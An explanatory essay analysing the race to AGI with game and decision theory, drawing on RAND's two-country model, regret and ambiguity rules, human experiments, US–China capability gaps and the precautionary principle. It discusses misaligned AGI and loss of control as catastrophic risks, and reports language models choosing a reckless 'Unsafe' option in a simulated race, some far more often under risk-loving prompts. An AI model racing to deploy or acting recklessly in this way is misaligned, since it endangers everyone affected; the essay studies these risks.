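*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, models a race between two countries. Each country chooses whether to develop AGI at the normal pace (Baseline) or at a faster pace (Accelerated) by moving resources away from reducing risk. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice.

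Exactly one country then develops AGI first and receives *A*. The other can still adopt the technology and receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with chance *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* when AGI arrives. This loss represents catastrophes such as misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

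Neither choice is the same as refraining in the six-state table, because somebody builds AGI even if both countries choose Baseline. The model is about haste. Averaging over who comes first gives one country these payoffs, and the other country's are the mirror image:

| | Rival chooses Baseline | Rival chooses Accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | (*A* + *B*)/2 | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
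| **Accelerated** | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | (*A* + *B*)/2 − *c* |

The outcome depends on how *c* compares with

$$g=(0.5-x)(A-B)$$

If one country accelerates while its rival stays at Baseline, the first gains *g*, leaving the cost aside, and the rival loses *g*.

If *g* is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. For example, if *A* = 10, *B* = 4, *x* = 0.3 and *c* = 1 (illustrative numbers, not RAND's), then *g* is 1.2. A country that accelerates gets 7.2 instead of 7 if its rival stays at Baseline, and 6 instead of 4.8 if its rival accelerates. Each country therefore accelerates whatever it expects its rival to do, and both end up with 6 when they could have had 7 by staying at Baseline.

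If *c* is larger than *g*, the countries are in a coordination game. With *c* at 5, the payoffs are:

| | Rival chooses Baseline | Rival chooses Accelerated | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Accelerated** | 3.2 | 2 | 2 |

Now each country does best by matching its rival. Mutual Baseline and mutual acceleration are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither country can do better by changing its choice alone. Both countries prefer mutual Baseline, which gives each a payoff of 7 instead of 2.

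Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Let *p* now be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. Meanwhile each country earns a return from ordinary AI: *C* if both stay at Baseline, *D* if both accelerate, and *F* if it accelerates alone. Suppose that both promise to stay at Baseline, and to accelerate for good once either of them has accelerated. Rearranging RAND's condition, a country does better by keeping its promise if

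$$c+\frac{p}{1-p}(C-D)>(1-p)\,g+p\,(F-D)$$

The left side is what a country that cheats loses once cooperation collapses, and the right side is what it gains in the round when it cheats. The threat of collapse can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. With *c* = 1, *C* = 1, *D* = 0.5 and *F* = 1.2, the threat works if AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in the next round, but fails if the chance is 90%. So restraint is hardest to sustain when AGI seems close, which is presumably when haste is most dangerous. For the threat to work, each country must also be able to tell when the other has accelerated.

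### Preparing for the rival's worst move

Abraham and colleagues assume that countries choose by average payoff and know which game they are playing. In the coordination game, though, a country has to predict what its rival will do, and it may not have a prediction it trusts. The following derivation, which is not taken from any source, applies maxmin to the rival's move.

Whichever option the country picks, the worst case is a rival that accelerates. The floor is then (*A* + *B*)/2 − *g* − *c* for Baseline and (*A* + *B*)/2 − *c* for Accelerated, so Accelerated is better by *g*, whatever the value of *c*. In the table above, the floors are 0.8 for Baseline and 2 for Accelerated. If the loss from the catastrophe, *c*, were 1,000 instead of 5, they would be −994.2 and −993, and a country following maxmin would still accelerate.

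If both countries follow maxmin, they race and get 2 each. Mutual Baseline would have given them 7 each, and neither would have had a reason to leave it. So with these payoffs, two cautious players can reason each other into a race. The cost of a catastrophe also cancels out in Tan's model, but Tan's players expect a race anyway, whereas here the countries race only because each guards against the other.

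### Why the catastrophe drops out

The result depends on RAND's assumption that one country accelerating is enough to cause all of the harm. Under this assumption, a country that assumes its rival will accelerate can't prevent any of the harm by holding back. Abraham and colleagues list the assumption among the model's limitations and say that changing it would change the game.

Suppose a second accelerating country adds a further loss *d*. The worst-case value of Accelerated falls by *d*, so maxmin switches to Baseline if *d* is larger than *g*. If *d* is 2, mutual acceleration is worth 0, less than Baseline's worst-case value of 0.8. Baseline is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither country needs a worst-case rule to choose it. As with two misaligned systems, an extra loss is plausible unless the first catastrophe leaves nothing more to lose.

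The model also assumes the catastrophe happens when one country accelerates but the careful country comes first. That makes sense if the danger is a war provoked by the race. It makes less sense if the danger is a misaligned AGI, since the country that built it had taken its time. Suppose instead that only an AGI built by an accelerating country causes the catastrophe. Staying at Baseline against an accelerating rival then avoids the catastrophe with chance *x*, and Baseline has the better floor if *xc* is larger than *g*, where *c* is the size of the catastrophe. With the original numbers, that happens once *c* exceeds 4, so the size of the catastrophe matters again. When *c* is 5, for example, the floor is 2.3 for Baseline and 2 for Accelerated.

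The derivation also treats probabilities oddly. The country refuses to put a probability on its rival's choice but trusts *x*, the chance that the slower country wins. If it applied maxmin to *x* as well, the worst case under either option would be coming second after at least one country had accelerated. Both options would then have the same worst-case payoff, *B* − *c*, or −1.

The two options also tie if the country cares about both countries' payoffs. The total is 14 if both stay at Baseline and 4 if one or both accelerate, because accelerating alone only moves *g* from one country to the other. The worst-case total is therefore 4 under either option, and Baseline never gives a lower total than accelerating. As with the company that counted its lost customers, maxmin favours racing only for a country that wants to be ahead of its rival in a world where the catastrophe has already happened.

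RAND's two countries also start out even. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) instead gives one side, the frontrunner, a lead in capability, and each side chooses between racing and a moratorium. A small lead is more likely to win when the technology is less uncertain. A frontrunner whose lead is bigger than the boost its rival gets from racing would therefore risk little by pausing. In RAND's terms, its *g* would be close to zero, and maxmin would give it almost no reason to accelerate.

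### Minimax regret

Maxmin compares the worst outcomes even when the country could have done little about them. Minimax regret looks instead at how much difference the choice makes. In each state, the regret of an option is the gap between its outcome and the best outcome that any available option would have given. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. With *a* and *a′* standing for options, since *c* is now a cost, it solves

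$$\min_{a\in C}\ \max_{s\in S}\ \Big[\max_{a'\in C} w(a',s)-w(a,s)\Big]$$

where *C*, *S* and *w* are the options, states and values from the formula for maxmin.

In RAND's coordination game, a country that stays at Baseline while its rival accelerates gets 0.8 instead of 2, a regret of 1.2. If it accelerates while its rival stays at Baseline, it gets 3.2 instead of 7, a regret of 3.8. Minimax regret therefore picks Baseline. In general, the two regrets are *g* and *c* − *g*, so the rule picks Baseline whenever *c* is more than twice *g*.

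The size of the catastrophe matters under this rule because accelerating against a restrained rival causes it. But the rule can still lead a country to accelerate when mutual restraint would be stable. If *c* is 2, for example, mutual Baseline is still an equilibrium, but the regrets are 1.2 for Baseline and 0.8 for Accelerated, so a country that minimises regret accelerates.

Some evidence suggests that people play games in roughly this way. *Iterated Regret Minimization* (Halpern and Pass, 2008) models players who discard every option that fails to minimise regret, then repeat the step with the options that remain. Halpern and Pass report that this matches how people behave in experiments on several well-known games where Nash equilibrium predicts badly. Under this procedure, with *c* at 5, both of RAND's countries would discard Accelerated in the first step and end up at mutual Baseline.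 *Minimax regret and strategic uncertainty* (Renou and Schlag, 2008) uses a related idea for players who doubt each other's rationality. Neither paper concerned AI, where the decision-makers are organisations and the stakes are far higher.

### Regret in the six-state table

Minimax regret also breaks the tie in the six-state table. The regrets are:

| State | Deploy | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate aligned, rival stays out | 0 | 10 |
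| Candidate aligned, rival deploys an aligned system | 0 | 3 |
| Candidate aligned, rival deploys a misaligned system | 0 | 0 |
| Candidate misaligned, rival stays out | 100 | 0 |
| Candidate misaligned, rival deploys an aligned system | 104 | 0 |
| Candidate misaligned, rival deploys a misaligned system | 0 | 0 |
| **Largest regret** | **104** | **10** |

Refraining wins easily. As under the protective criterion, the two states with a misaligned rival have no influence on the choice.

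This changes if the developer's aligned system would neutralise a rival's misaligned one. Deploying in the third state might then score 7, the value of two aligned systems, instead of −100. Refraining in that state would then carry a regret of 107, more than the 104 for deploying, so the rule now picks Deploy.

The reversal is real, but it depends on small differences among the good outcomes. This is because each option now has a state in which it allows a catastrophe that the other would have prevented, and the two catastrophes are equally bad. If neutralising the rival's system did some damage and left the world at 3 instead of 7, the regret of refraining would be 103 and the rule would pick Refrain again. The rule also does not factor in how likely it is that an aligned system could actually stop a misaligned one.

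Another awkward feature of minimax regret is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. In the version where deploying scores 7 in the third state, the developer deploys. But it might also have the option of holding its system back and giving the rival its research on useful applications. This lowers the score by 1 point in every state, and raises the value of the rival's aligned system on its own from 4 to 10. When the developer's system is misaligned and the rival's is aligned, the best available outcome is now 9 instead of 4, so the maximum regret of deploying rises to 109. The maximum regret of refraining stays at 107. For sharing the research it is 108, because sharing doesn't stop the rival's misaligned system and still loses a point. The developer therefore refrains instead of deploying, even though it doesn't share its research.

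### How much pessimism does a race require?

Between trusting a rival completely and assuming the worst, there is a lot of room. Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper (2003), in *Ambiguity and Social Interaction*, describe players who expect something in particular of each other but are not sure of it. Such a player values an option at

$$\gamma\times\text{worst}+\lambda\times\text{best}+(1-\gamma-\lambda)\times\text{expected}$$

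where *γ* measures pessimism and *λ* measures optimism. If both are zero, the player trusts its expectation fully. If *γ* is 1, the player is following maxmin.

Applying this to RAND's coordination game (again a derivation not found in any source) shows how extreme the earlier result is. Suppose a country expects its rival to choose Baseline, has no optimism, and puts weight *γ* on the worst case. It values Baseline at 7(1 − *γ*) + 0.8*γ* and Accelerated at 3.2(1 − *γ*) + 2*γ*, so it chooses Baseline as long as *γ* is below 0.76. The general threshold is 1 − *g*/*c*, so a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000 would raise it to 0.9988. A bigger catastrophe therefore makes restraint more robust for every pessimist except one who follows maxmin exactly.

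That is reassuring only if the country already expects its rival to show restraint. If it expects the rival to accelerate, it will accelerate too, whether or not it is pessimistic.

Eichberger and colleagues find a similar threshold in a model of peace-making, developed with conflicts such as those in Northern Ireland and between Israel and the Palestinians in mind. Two parties each decide how much costly effort to make, and only full effort by both brings peace. For intermediate costs there are two equilibria, one where both make full effort and one where neither makes any. If the parties are pessimistic enough, only the no-effort equilibrium remains. Suppose, for illustration, that peace is worth 10 to each party, full effort costs 4, and full effort by one side alone brings each side a benefit of 1. A party that expects full effort from the other side will still make no effort if it puts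 more than 62.5% of the weight on the worst case.

### When pessimism makes people do more

Ambiguity about what others will do can sometimes encourage cooperation. Eichberger and Kelsey (2002), in *Strategic complements, substitutes, and ambiguity*, showed that its effect depends on whether players' efforts are complements or substitutes, and that it may reduce free-riding on contributions to a public good. Efforts are complements if more effort by one player makes effort by another more worthwhile, and substitutes if it makes the other's effort less necessary. In later work with several co-authors, Kelsey reports that ambiguity lowers contributions when they are complements and raises them when they are substitutes.

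Two games in *Dragon Slaying with Ambiguity* (le Roux and Kelsey, 2015) illustrate the reason. Two players each contribute between 100 and 150, and pay half of what they contribute. In the weakest-link game, both receive the smaller contribution, as when an island is only as safe as its lowest sea wall. Contributing 100 guarantees a payoff of 50, while contributing 150 yields 75 if the other player does the same but 25 if the other contributes 100. In the best-shot game, both receive the larger contribution, as when one knight's victory over a dragon saves the whole village. Contributing 150 now guarantees 75, while contributing 100 yields 100 if the other player contributes 150 but 50 if the other contributes 100. A player who guards against the worst case will contribute 100 in the weakest-link game and 150 in the best-shot game.

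Restraint in RAND's coordination game resembles a weakest-link problem, since it prevents the catastrophe only if both countries hold back. Safety research that anyone can copy is more like a best-shot problem, since one developer's work can benefit everyone. A developer that expects little from its rivals therefore has a reason to do more of that research itself, even if the same pessimism makes it reluctant to slow down.

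### What people do in experiments

Le Roux and Kelsey had 181 students in Britain and India play both games. Of 241 pairs of choices, 84 combined a low contribution in the weakest-link game with a high one in the best-shot game, as expected if players are pessimistic, and 42 showed the opposite pattern. But only 8% to 28% of players, depending on the opponent, made the maxmin choice of 100 in the weakest-link game. The experiment had no comparison group that knew how likely each of the opponent's moves was, so it can't show that ambiguity caused the pattern. The researchers tried to increase ambiguity by matching some British players with students in India, but those players were, if anything, slightly less cautious.

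*An Experimental Study on the Effect of Ambiguity in a Coordination Game* (Kelsey and le Roux, 2014) reports a result that looks stronger. One player chose between two options whose payoffs depended on coordinating with a partner and a third, safe option that paid a fixed amount. Nash equilibrium rules out the safe option when it pays between 100 and 300, yet 73% of players took it when it paid 120, and 98% took it when it paid 260.

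But most of these choices can be explained without ambiguity aversion. The partners chose between their two moves roughly at random, so the better of the two risky options paid 300 about half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of about 150. Any safe payment above 150 was a better bet. Choosing the safe option at 120 is stronger evidence of ambiguity aversion, though ordinary dislike of risk could also explain it. Kelsey and le Roux suggest repeating the game against a computer that plays with known odds, which would separate the two explanations.

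The same participants also bet on balls drawn from urns with partly unknown contents. Those who avoided ambiguity in the game were not noticeably more likely to avoid it with the urns. Kelsey and Le Roux (2017), in *Strategic ambiguity and decision-making*, likewise found that ambiguity had a bigger effect in games than in bets on urns. A general test of how someone handles uncertainty may therefore be a weak predictor of how that person would treat a rival.

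Ambiguity seems to make no difference in some games. In *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments* (2022), Brañas-Garza, Cabrales and colleagues put 1,500 people in Spain into groups of five that could pool money to protect a shared safe from theft. Some groups knew the odds of a theft and the chances that a given sum would be enough to protect the safe, while others were given only ranges. A model of players using maxmin predicted that groups with less information would contribute more, but the average effect was zero. The ambiguity was about the thief and the safe, not about what other members would do, so the result counts more against maxmin as a general description of how people decide than against pessimism about rivals.

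The experiments suggest that doubt about another player often makes people cautious, but that few are as cautious as maxmin requires. They are weaker evidence about companies, which make such decisions collectively and can study a rival for years.

### Does maxmin suit a rival with interests of its own?

Maxmin makes sense in a game like chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss, so your opponent wants to make the move that is worst for you. But in RAND's analysis, with *c* at 5, a rival that expected Baseline and accelerated anyway would get 3.2 instead of 7. It would lose 3.8 to make the other country lose 6.2, which only a very hostile rival would want to do.

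Still, a rival can accelerate without being hostile. It might fear that the other country will accelerate, in which case joining the race gives it 2 instead of 0.8. If both countries follow maxmin, each is right to fear this. Or it might think the danger is smaller. A rival that put the cost at 1 would see itself in a prisoner's dilemma and would accelerate whatever it expected the other country to do. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries agree about the risks but acknowledge that real countries may not. An accelerating rival therefore belongs on the list of states. If there is a mistake, it is ignoring everything the developer knows about how likely that state is.

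Eichberger and colleagues illustrate a middle course, in which a firm treats a rival's interests as evidence of what the rival will do, but not as a guarantee. Their example is a firm considering whether to enter a monopolist's market. Once the firm has entered, the monopolist does better by sharing the market than by starting a price war that would hurt both. The newcomer can see this and still hesitate. If it would earn 3 from sharing and lose 6 in a price war, a pessimistic newcomer enters only if its confidence that the monopolist will act in its own interest is above two thirds.

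In *Feedback design in games with ambiguity-averse players*, Koessler and Pahlke model players who use maxmin but consider only those strategies of the other players that fit what they have observed, so evidence can narrow the worst case. With complete information, the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and with no information it is maxmin over everything the others could do. If a country in RAND's game could establish that its rival's chance of accelerating was below 76%, it would choose Baseline even in the worst remaining case. But Koessler and Pahlke's players learn from a long record of people playing the same game. A race to AGI has no such record, so a country would have to rely on other evidence about what its rival is doing.

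In *Ambiguity when playing coordination games across cultures*, Laban-Peryman and Kelsey had British and East Asian students play coordination games with partners from their own or the other culture. The players seemed to rely on cultural stereotypes to predict what their partners would do. A developer that relies on a stereotype of its rival, instead of assuming the worst case, may not predict the rival's behavior any better.

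Maxmin treats the rival's choice as already fixed, which suits a game in which both sides move at once. Suppose instead that one country can visibly commit to a choice before the other decides, and that both put the cost at 5. If the first country commits to Baseline, the second country's best reply is also Baseline, and both get 7. If the first accelerates, the second will too, and both get 2. The first country therefore protects itself better by openly holding back than by accelerating, as long as it is confident that its rival sees the danger in the same way. Without that confidence, the floor for Baseline is still 0.8.

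## How sure can a developer be that a rival will deploy?

The choice between racing and holding back has depended, so far, on what a developer believes about its rival. In public debate that belief often takes the form of the remark that "they will do it anyway", which runs together three claims:

- The rival is able to deploy a comparably dangerous system soon.
- It would deploy that system if the developer refrained.
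- The developer's own deployment would not change what the rival does.

A developer that is able to deploy a model may choose not to, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it decided against releasing Claude Mythos to the public. A rival may be eager to deploy but lack the chips. And a rival that would eventually deploy anyway might do it sooner, or after less testing, because another developer went first.

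As the pre-emption threshold showed, the remark is a safety argument for deploying only if the last claim is false. Anyone making that argument has to believe that going first would stop the rival or make its system harmless. That belief is much more specific and needs its own evidence.

### Which responses belong on the list of states?

In the six-state table, the developer cannot influence the rival's move. This is a mistake if the rival watches the developer and reacts. The table should then list the ways the rival might respond to the developer, not the rival's moves. To keep the table small, suppose the developer knows that its own candidate is aligned and that the rival's system is misaligned. The payoffs are the same as before.

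| How the rival responds | Deploy | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Deploys whatever the developer does | −100 | −100 |
| Stays out whatever the developer does | 10 | 0 |
| Deploys only if the developer deploys | −100 | 0 |
| Deploys only if the developer refrains | 10 | −100 |

If the rival would deploy only in response, the developer's own deployment brings on the catastrophe. A developer that treats the rival's move as fixed misses this case because it considers only the top two rows. Deploying is never worse in those rows and sometimes better, so the developer can decide to deploy without learning anything about the rival. A householder could argue in the same way that it is cheaper not to buy a lock whether or not burglars come, but this ignores the lock's effect on whether they come.

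The worst case has to range over plausible responses, not all conceivable ones. All four responses are conceivable, so including them all would give both options a floor of −100, and maxmin would produce a tie. Evidence would rarely break that tie, because it rarely makes a response inconceivable. A reasonable test of plausibility is whether the developer can explain how the rival would carry out the response, with resources it has or could soon get, and why it would want to, given what it believes.

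Evidence can then change the maxmin choice. If it rules out both responses in which the rival deploys when the developer refrains, the worst-case payoff from refraining is 0 and the maxmin choice is Refrain. If it rules out both responses in which the rival deploys when the developer deploys, the worst-case payoff from deploying is 10 and the maxmin choice is Deploy. The second result holds only while the developer knows that its candidate is aligned.

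Judging which responses are "plausible" does, to some extent, bring back the probabilities that the developer said it lacked. But dismissing a response as far-fetched takes a coarser judgement than assigning it a probability, and a developer that won't make even that judgement will get little guidance from maxmin. Bias is probably a bigger problem, because a company that wants to deploy may readily believe that its restraint would lead a rival to deploy, and dismiss the possibility that its own release would do so.

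### Could a rival deploy a comparable system soon?

For a leading American company, the nearest rivals are other American companies. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models that scored between the two. So there is little doubt that some rival could deploy a comparable model soon, and the argument is mostly about China.

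Estimates of the American lead over China differ widely. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* quotes Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which called the gap "effectively closed" and put it at 2.7% in March. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a 3% gap on the LiveBench benchmark in October, down from 9% in May. But CAISI, the American government's testing centre, concluded in the spring that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind and that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts that result with the Artificial Analysis index, where the gap had held fairly steady.

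Part of the disagreement comes from how the lead is measured. The 3% lead on LiveBench is the difference between scores of 81.1 and 83.4, and when models approach the top of a test, a large difference in ability can produce a small difference in score. The lead looks more substantial when measured in time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Every model at the frontier of its index in that period was American, but according to the Stanford report, the two countries traded the lead several times.

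The measured gap between models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares the best closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and which include most of the leading Chinese ones. The open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Håvard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, suggests in Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* that Chinese labs may be tailoring their models to the public benchmarks, possibly without meaning to.

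Tests of dangerous skills matter most to a developer worried about a comparably dangerous system. British and American government institutes jointly tested how well Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could turn known software flaws into working attacks. It averaged 32.2%, against 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. But Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models.

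Measuring the lag in months lets a developer compare it with the length of a possible delay. If the lag is seven months, a three-month delay for more testing would end before a Chinese rival could match the candidate system, but a two-year pause would not. The comparison is less reassuring if a system much less capable than the leader's could already cause a catastrophe.

The lag may also change. Tom's Hardware reports that tighter American rules on renting out chips, together with better defences against copying, could widen it to nine months. It adds that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases because it lacked chips. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, said in June that the company could match Anthropic's Fable before the first quarter of 2027, according to Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026).

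### Would it deploy if the developer held back?

Progress in capability shows only what a rival could do, but people who think Chinese developers will deploy regardless tend to infer it from how quickly those developers are improving. Geo News reports that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, responded to GLM-5.2 by saying that "we cannot afford to do things that slow our companies down".

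Better evidence comes from what Chinese companies have released. Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.2 (the numbers that make the model work), so nobody can recall the model. The government institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks.

The chance that at least one rival deploys also depends on the number of rivals. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. Suppose ten rivals could each deploy a dangerous system, each with a 20% chance of doing so. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one deploys is about 89%. If they all depend on the same chips and the same regulator, and so all deploy or all stay out, it is 20%. The real figure is presumably in between, but a developer that models "the rival" as a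 single cautious company will underestimate the danger.

The Chinese government could, however, stop a company from deploying a model. Abiri (2025) points out in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, including security assessments before release, and that regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for roughly six months. It is less clear that the government would stop a deployment because of misalignment. According to Abiri, most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standard. Kimi K3 also reached the public despite its weak safeguards.

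All of this evidence concerns systems that could not cause a global catastrophe. Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* says that today's Chinese open models don't seem capable of much damage yet. A company that releases a model useful to hackers might refuse to release one that it thought could kill its own staff. The more worrying possibility is that the company would not recognize the danger.

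### Is there a race to win?

Scholars also dispute how much a lead is worth. In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI competition has no endpoint and that a country that pulls ahead gains only a temporary advantage, because ideas spread through publications, staff who change jobs, copying and espionage. They accept that an American lead is worth having, but not that it justifies dropping ordinary safety regulation. Abiri makes a similar argument using Stanford's earlier figures, which show the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrinking from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025.

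The evidence from 2026 partly supports this. If Chinese models trail by about seven months, any given capability spreads within a year. But the leader keeps improving too, so it can stay ahead even though no particular advantage lasts. On Epoch AI's measure, the United States has led since 2023.

Whether a persistent lead of several months matters depends largely on how much AI speeds up AI research. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that self-improving systems could compound an early advantage, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let competitors catch up. They also discuss technologies where leads have lasted for decades, such as stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips. These depend on factories and know-how that are hard to copy. If AI comes to depend more on similar resources, leads could last longer.

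A developer could accept everything in Arbel and Tokson's argument for doubting the race and still include a rival's deployment among the states it considers. If knowledge leaks as fast as they say, rivals will soon be able to deploy comparable systems, which is the first thing that people who say "they will do it anyway" want to establish. The leaks give a reason to doubt the race because they undermine the benefit of going first.

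Beliefs about a race can also help to create one. Arbel and Tokson describe each country's investment as a signal that makes the other feel threatened and invest more. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that leaders may attack a rival's AI programme because they believe it is close to success, even if it isn't. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps thinks that a faster and more open race might be safer because it would shorten the period in which countries have to guess. A rival also responds to what a developer says about it in public.

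### How do people respond to a reckless competitor?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested such responses directly. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie. A winner could then lose everything, with a probability that rose with the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

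Players chose Unsafe 58% of the time, and still about 56% of the time when the maximum risk was 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum of 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices, but the results supported neither prediction. The opponent's last move was a better predictor. In the fullest model of 2,888 decisions by 338 players, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 for a player who had just played Safe. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

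The finding in the study's title is less certain. When both players had just played Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead. This result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the model left out players' first-round choices. For players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate went in the opposite direction. Even the effect of the opponent's move shrank, to a multiplier of about 1.3 (*p* = 0.057), in a model that accounted for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. The results are exploratory, and the researchers caution against reading them as cause and effect.

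The game also leaves out the risk to others that makes the developer's problem hard. A misaligned system could harm everyone, but in the game only a winner could suffer a setback, and it lost only its own earnings. Players saw every move their opponent made, stood to gain a bonus of at most £5, faced no regulators and had no reputation to protect. An opponent's Unsafe move also put that opponent half a step ahead in a contest for a prize far larger than the payoff from any round, so players may have replied with Unsafe simply to improve their chance of winning it.

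The experiment supports only the fairly modest claim that people often respond to recklessness by being reckless themselves. That makes a rival that deploys because the developer did plausible enough to belong on the list.

### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the game and collected 60 records of play from each. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose it 33% of the time, and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite chose it 83% of the time.

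The models also differed in how much they reacted to their opponent. When the researchers fitted a statistical model to predict the next move, the opponent's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight for people, 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 and only 4% for GPT-5-nano. Instructions that described the head of the company as a lover of risk, instead of as very cautious, raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

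Some of this play may reflect confusion. In a separate check, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Pham and colleagues limit their conclusions to the models and prompts they tested. Still, if a developer simulates its rival with a language model, the result could depend more on the choice of model and the wording of the prompt than on the rival.

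### Does a leader's deployment speed up its followers?

Actual releases are more direct evidence, although nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Arbel and Tokson's main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which worked through problems at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked at scale. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. The timing fits the view that followers learn from a leader's success where to put their effort, but doesn't prove it, because DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea.

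Copying gives followers more tangible help. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic has documented more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributes to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. How much distillation helps is disputed. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi concludes that distillation from Claude explains part of Kimi K3's strength but nowhere near all of it, and Semafor notes that some experts doubt the White House's claim that Moonshot distilled the model from Fable.

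A developer that keeps its system private denies rivals the outputs they would need for distillation, but they may still learn what is possible from an announcement or a published test score. A leading developer can also deploy its system while making distillation harder, so how it deploys may matter as much as whether it does. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation, and DeepSeek is reportedly having trouble because American companies now obscure their models' reasoning.

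Holding back can help rivals as well. On June 12, 2026, the American government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. The Chinese developer Zhipu announced GLM-5.2 the next day. Zhipu must have prepared its release well before the shutdown, so the timing is not evidence that it deployed because Fable 5 was unavailable. But some experts told Geo News that the restrictions, along with a delay to an OpenAI model, increased demand for GLM-5.2. This is evidence that a leader loses customers to a rival when its model is unavailable, and the added revenue could fund the rival's next system.

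Pre-emption requires a rival to stay out because the leader deployed first, and no rival did so in these cases. Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could turn a lead into a lasting victory only by conquering its competitor, destroying its capacity for AI research or threatening it with annihilation. A sufficiently powerful aligned system might find a gentler way to contain a rival's misaligned one. But a developer that counts on this should be able to say what its system would do to the rival and whether the developer would be willing to order it.

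## What does the precautionary principle say when holding back is also dangerous?

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for measures against a possible grave harm before anyone has proved what causes it. It could support holding back, as a precaution against the developer's own system, but it could also support deploying first to stop a dangerous rival, since that too is meant as a precaution.

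### The three parts of the principle

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel identifies three parts in every application of the principle: a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. If the possible harm is serious enough and the evidence for it is good enough, the decision-maker should take the precaution.

Versions of the principle fill in these parts differently. The usual example of a weak version is the Rio Declaration, a 1992 United Nations statement. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, by a group of scientists, lawyers and activists, is stronger. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) quotes a strong version that covers only catastrophes. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) quotes an even more demanding one from 2002 testimony to the US Senate.

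| Version | Possible harm | Evidence needed | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Don't use the doubt as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, even if some causal links are unproven | Take precautionary measures; the activity's proponent has the burden of proof |
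| Catastrophe | A catastrophe | A scientifically plausible mechanism | Phase out the activity or significantly restrict it |
| Senate testimony | Significant damage | Any scientific uncertainty about the damage | Prevent the activity until evidence shows that the damage will not occur |

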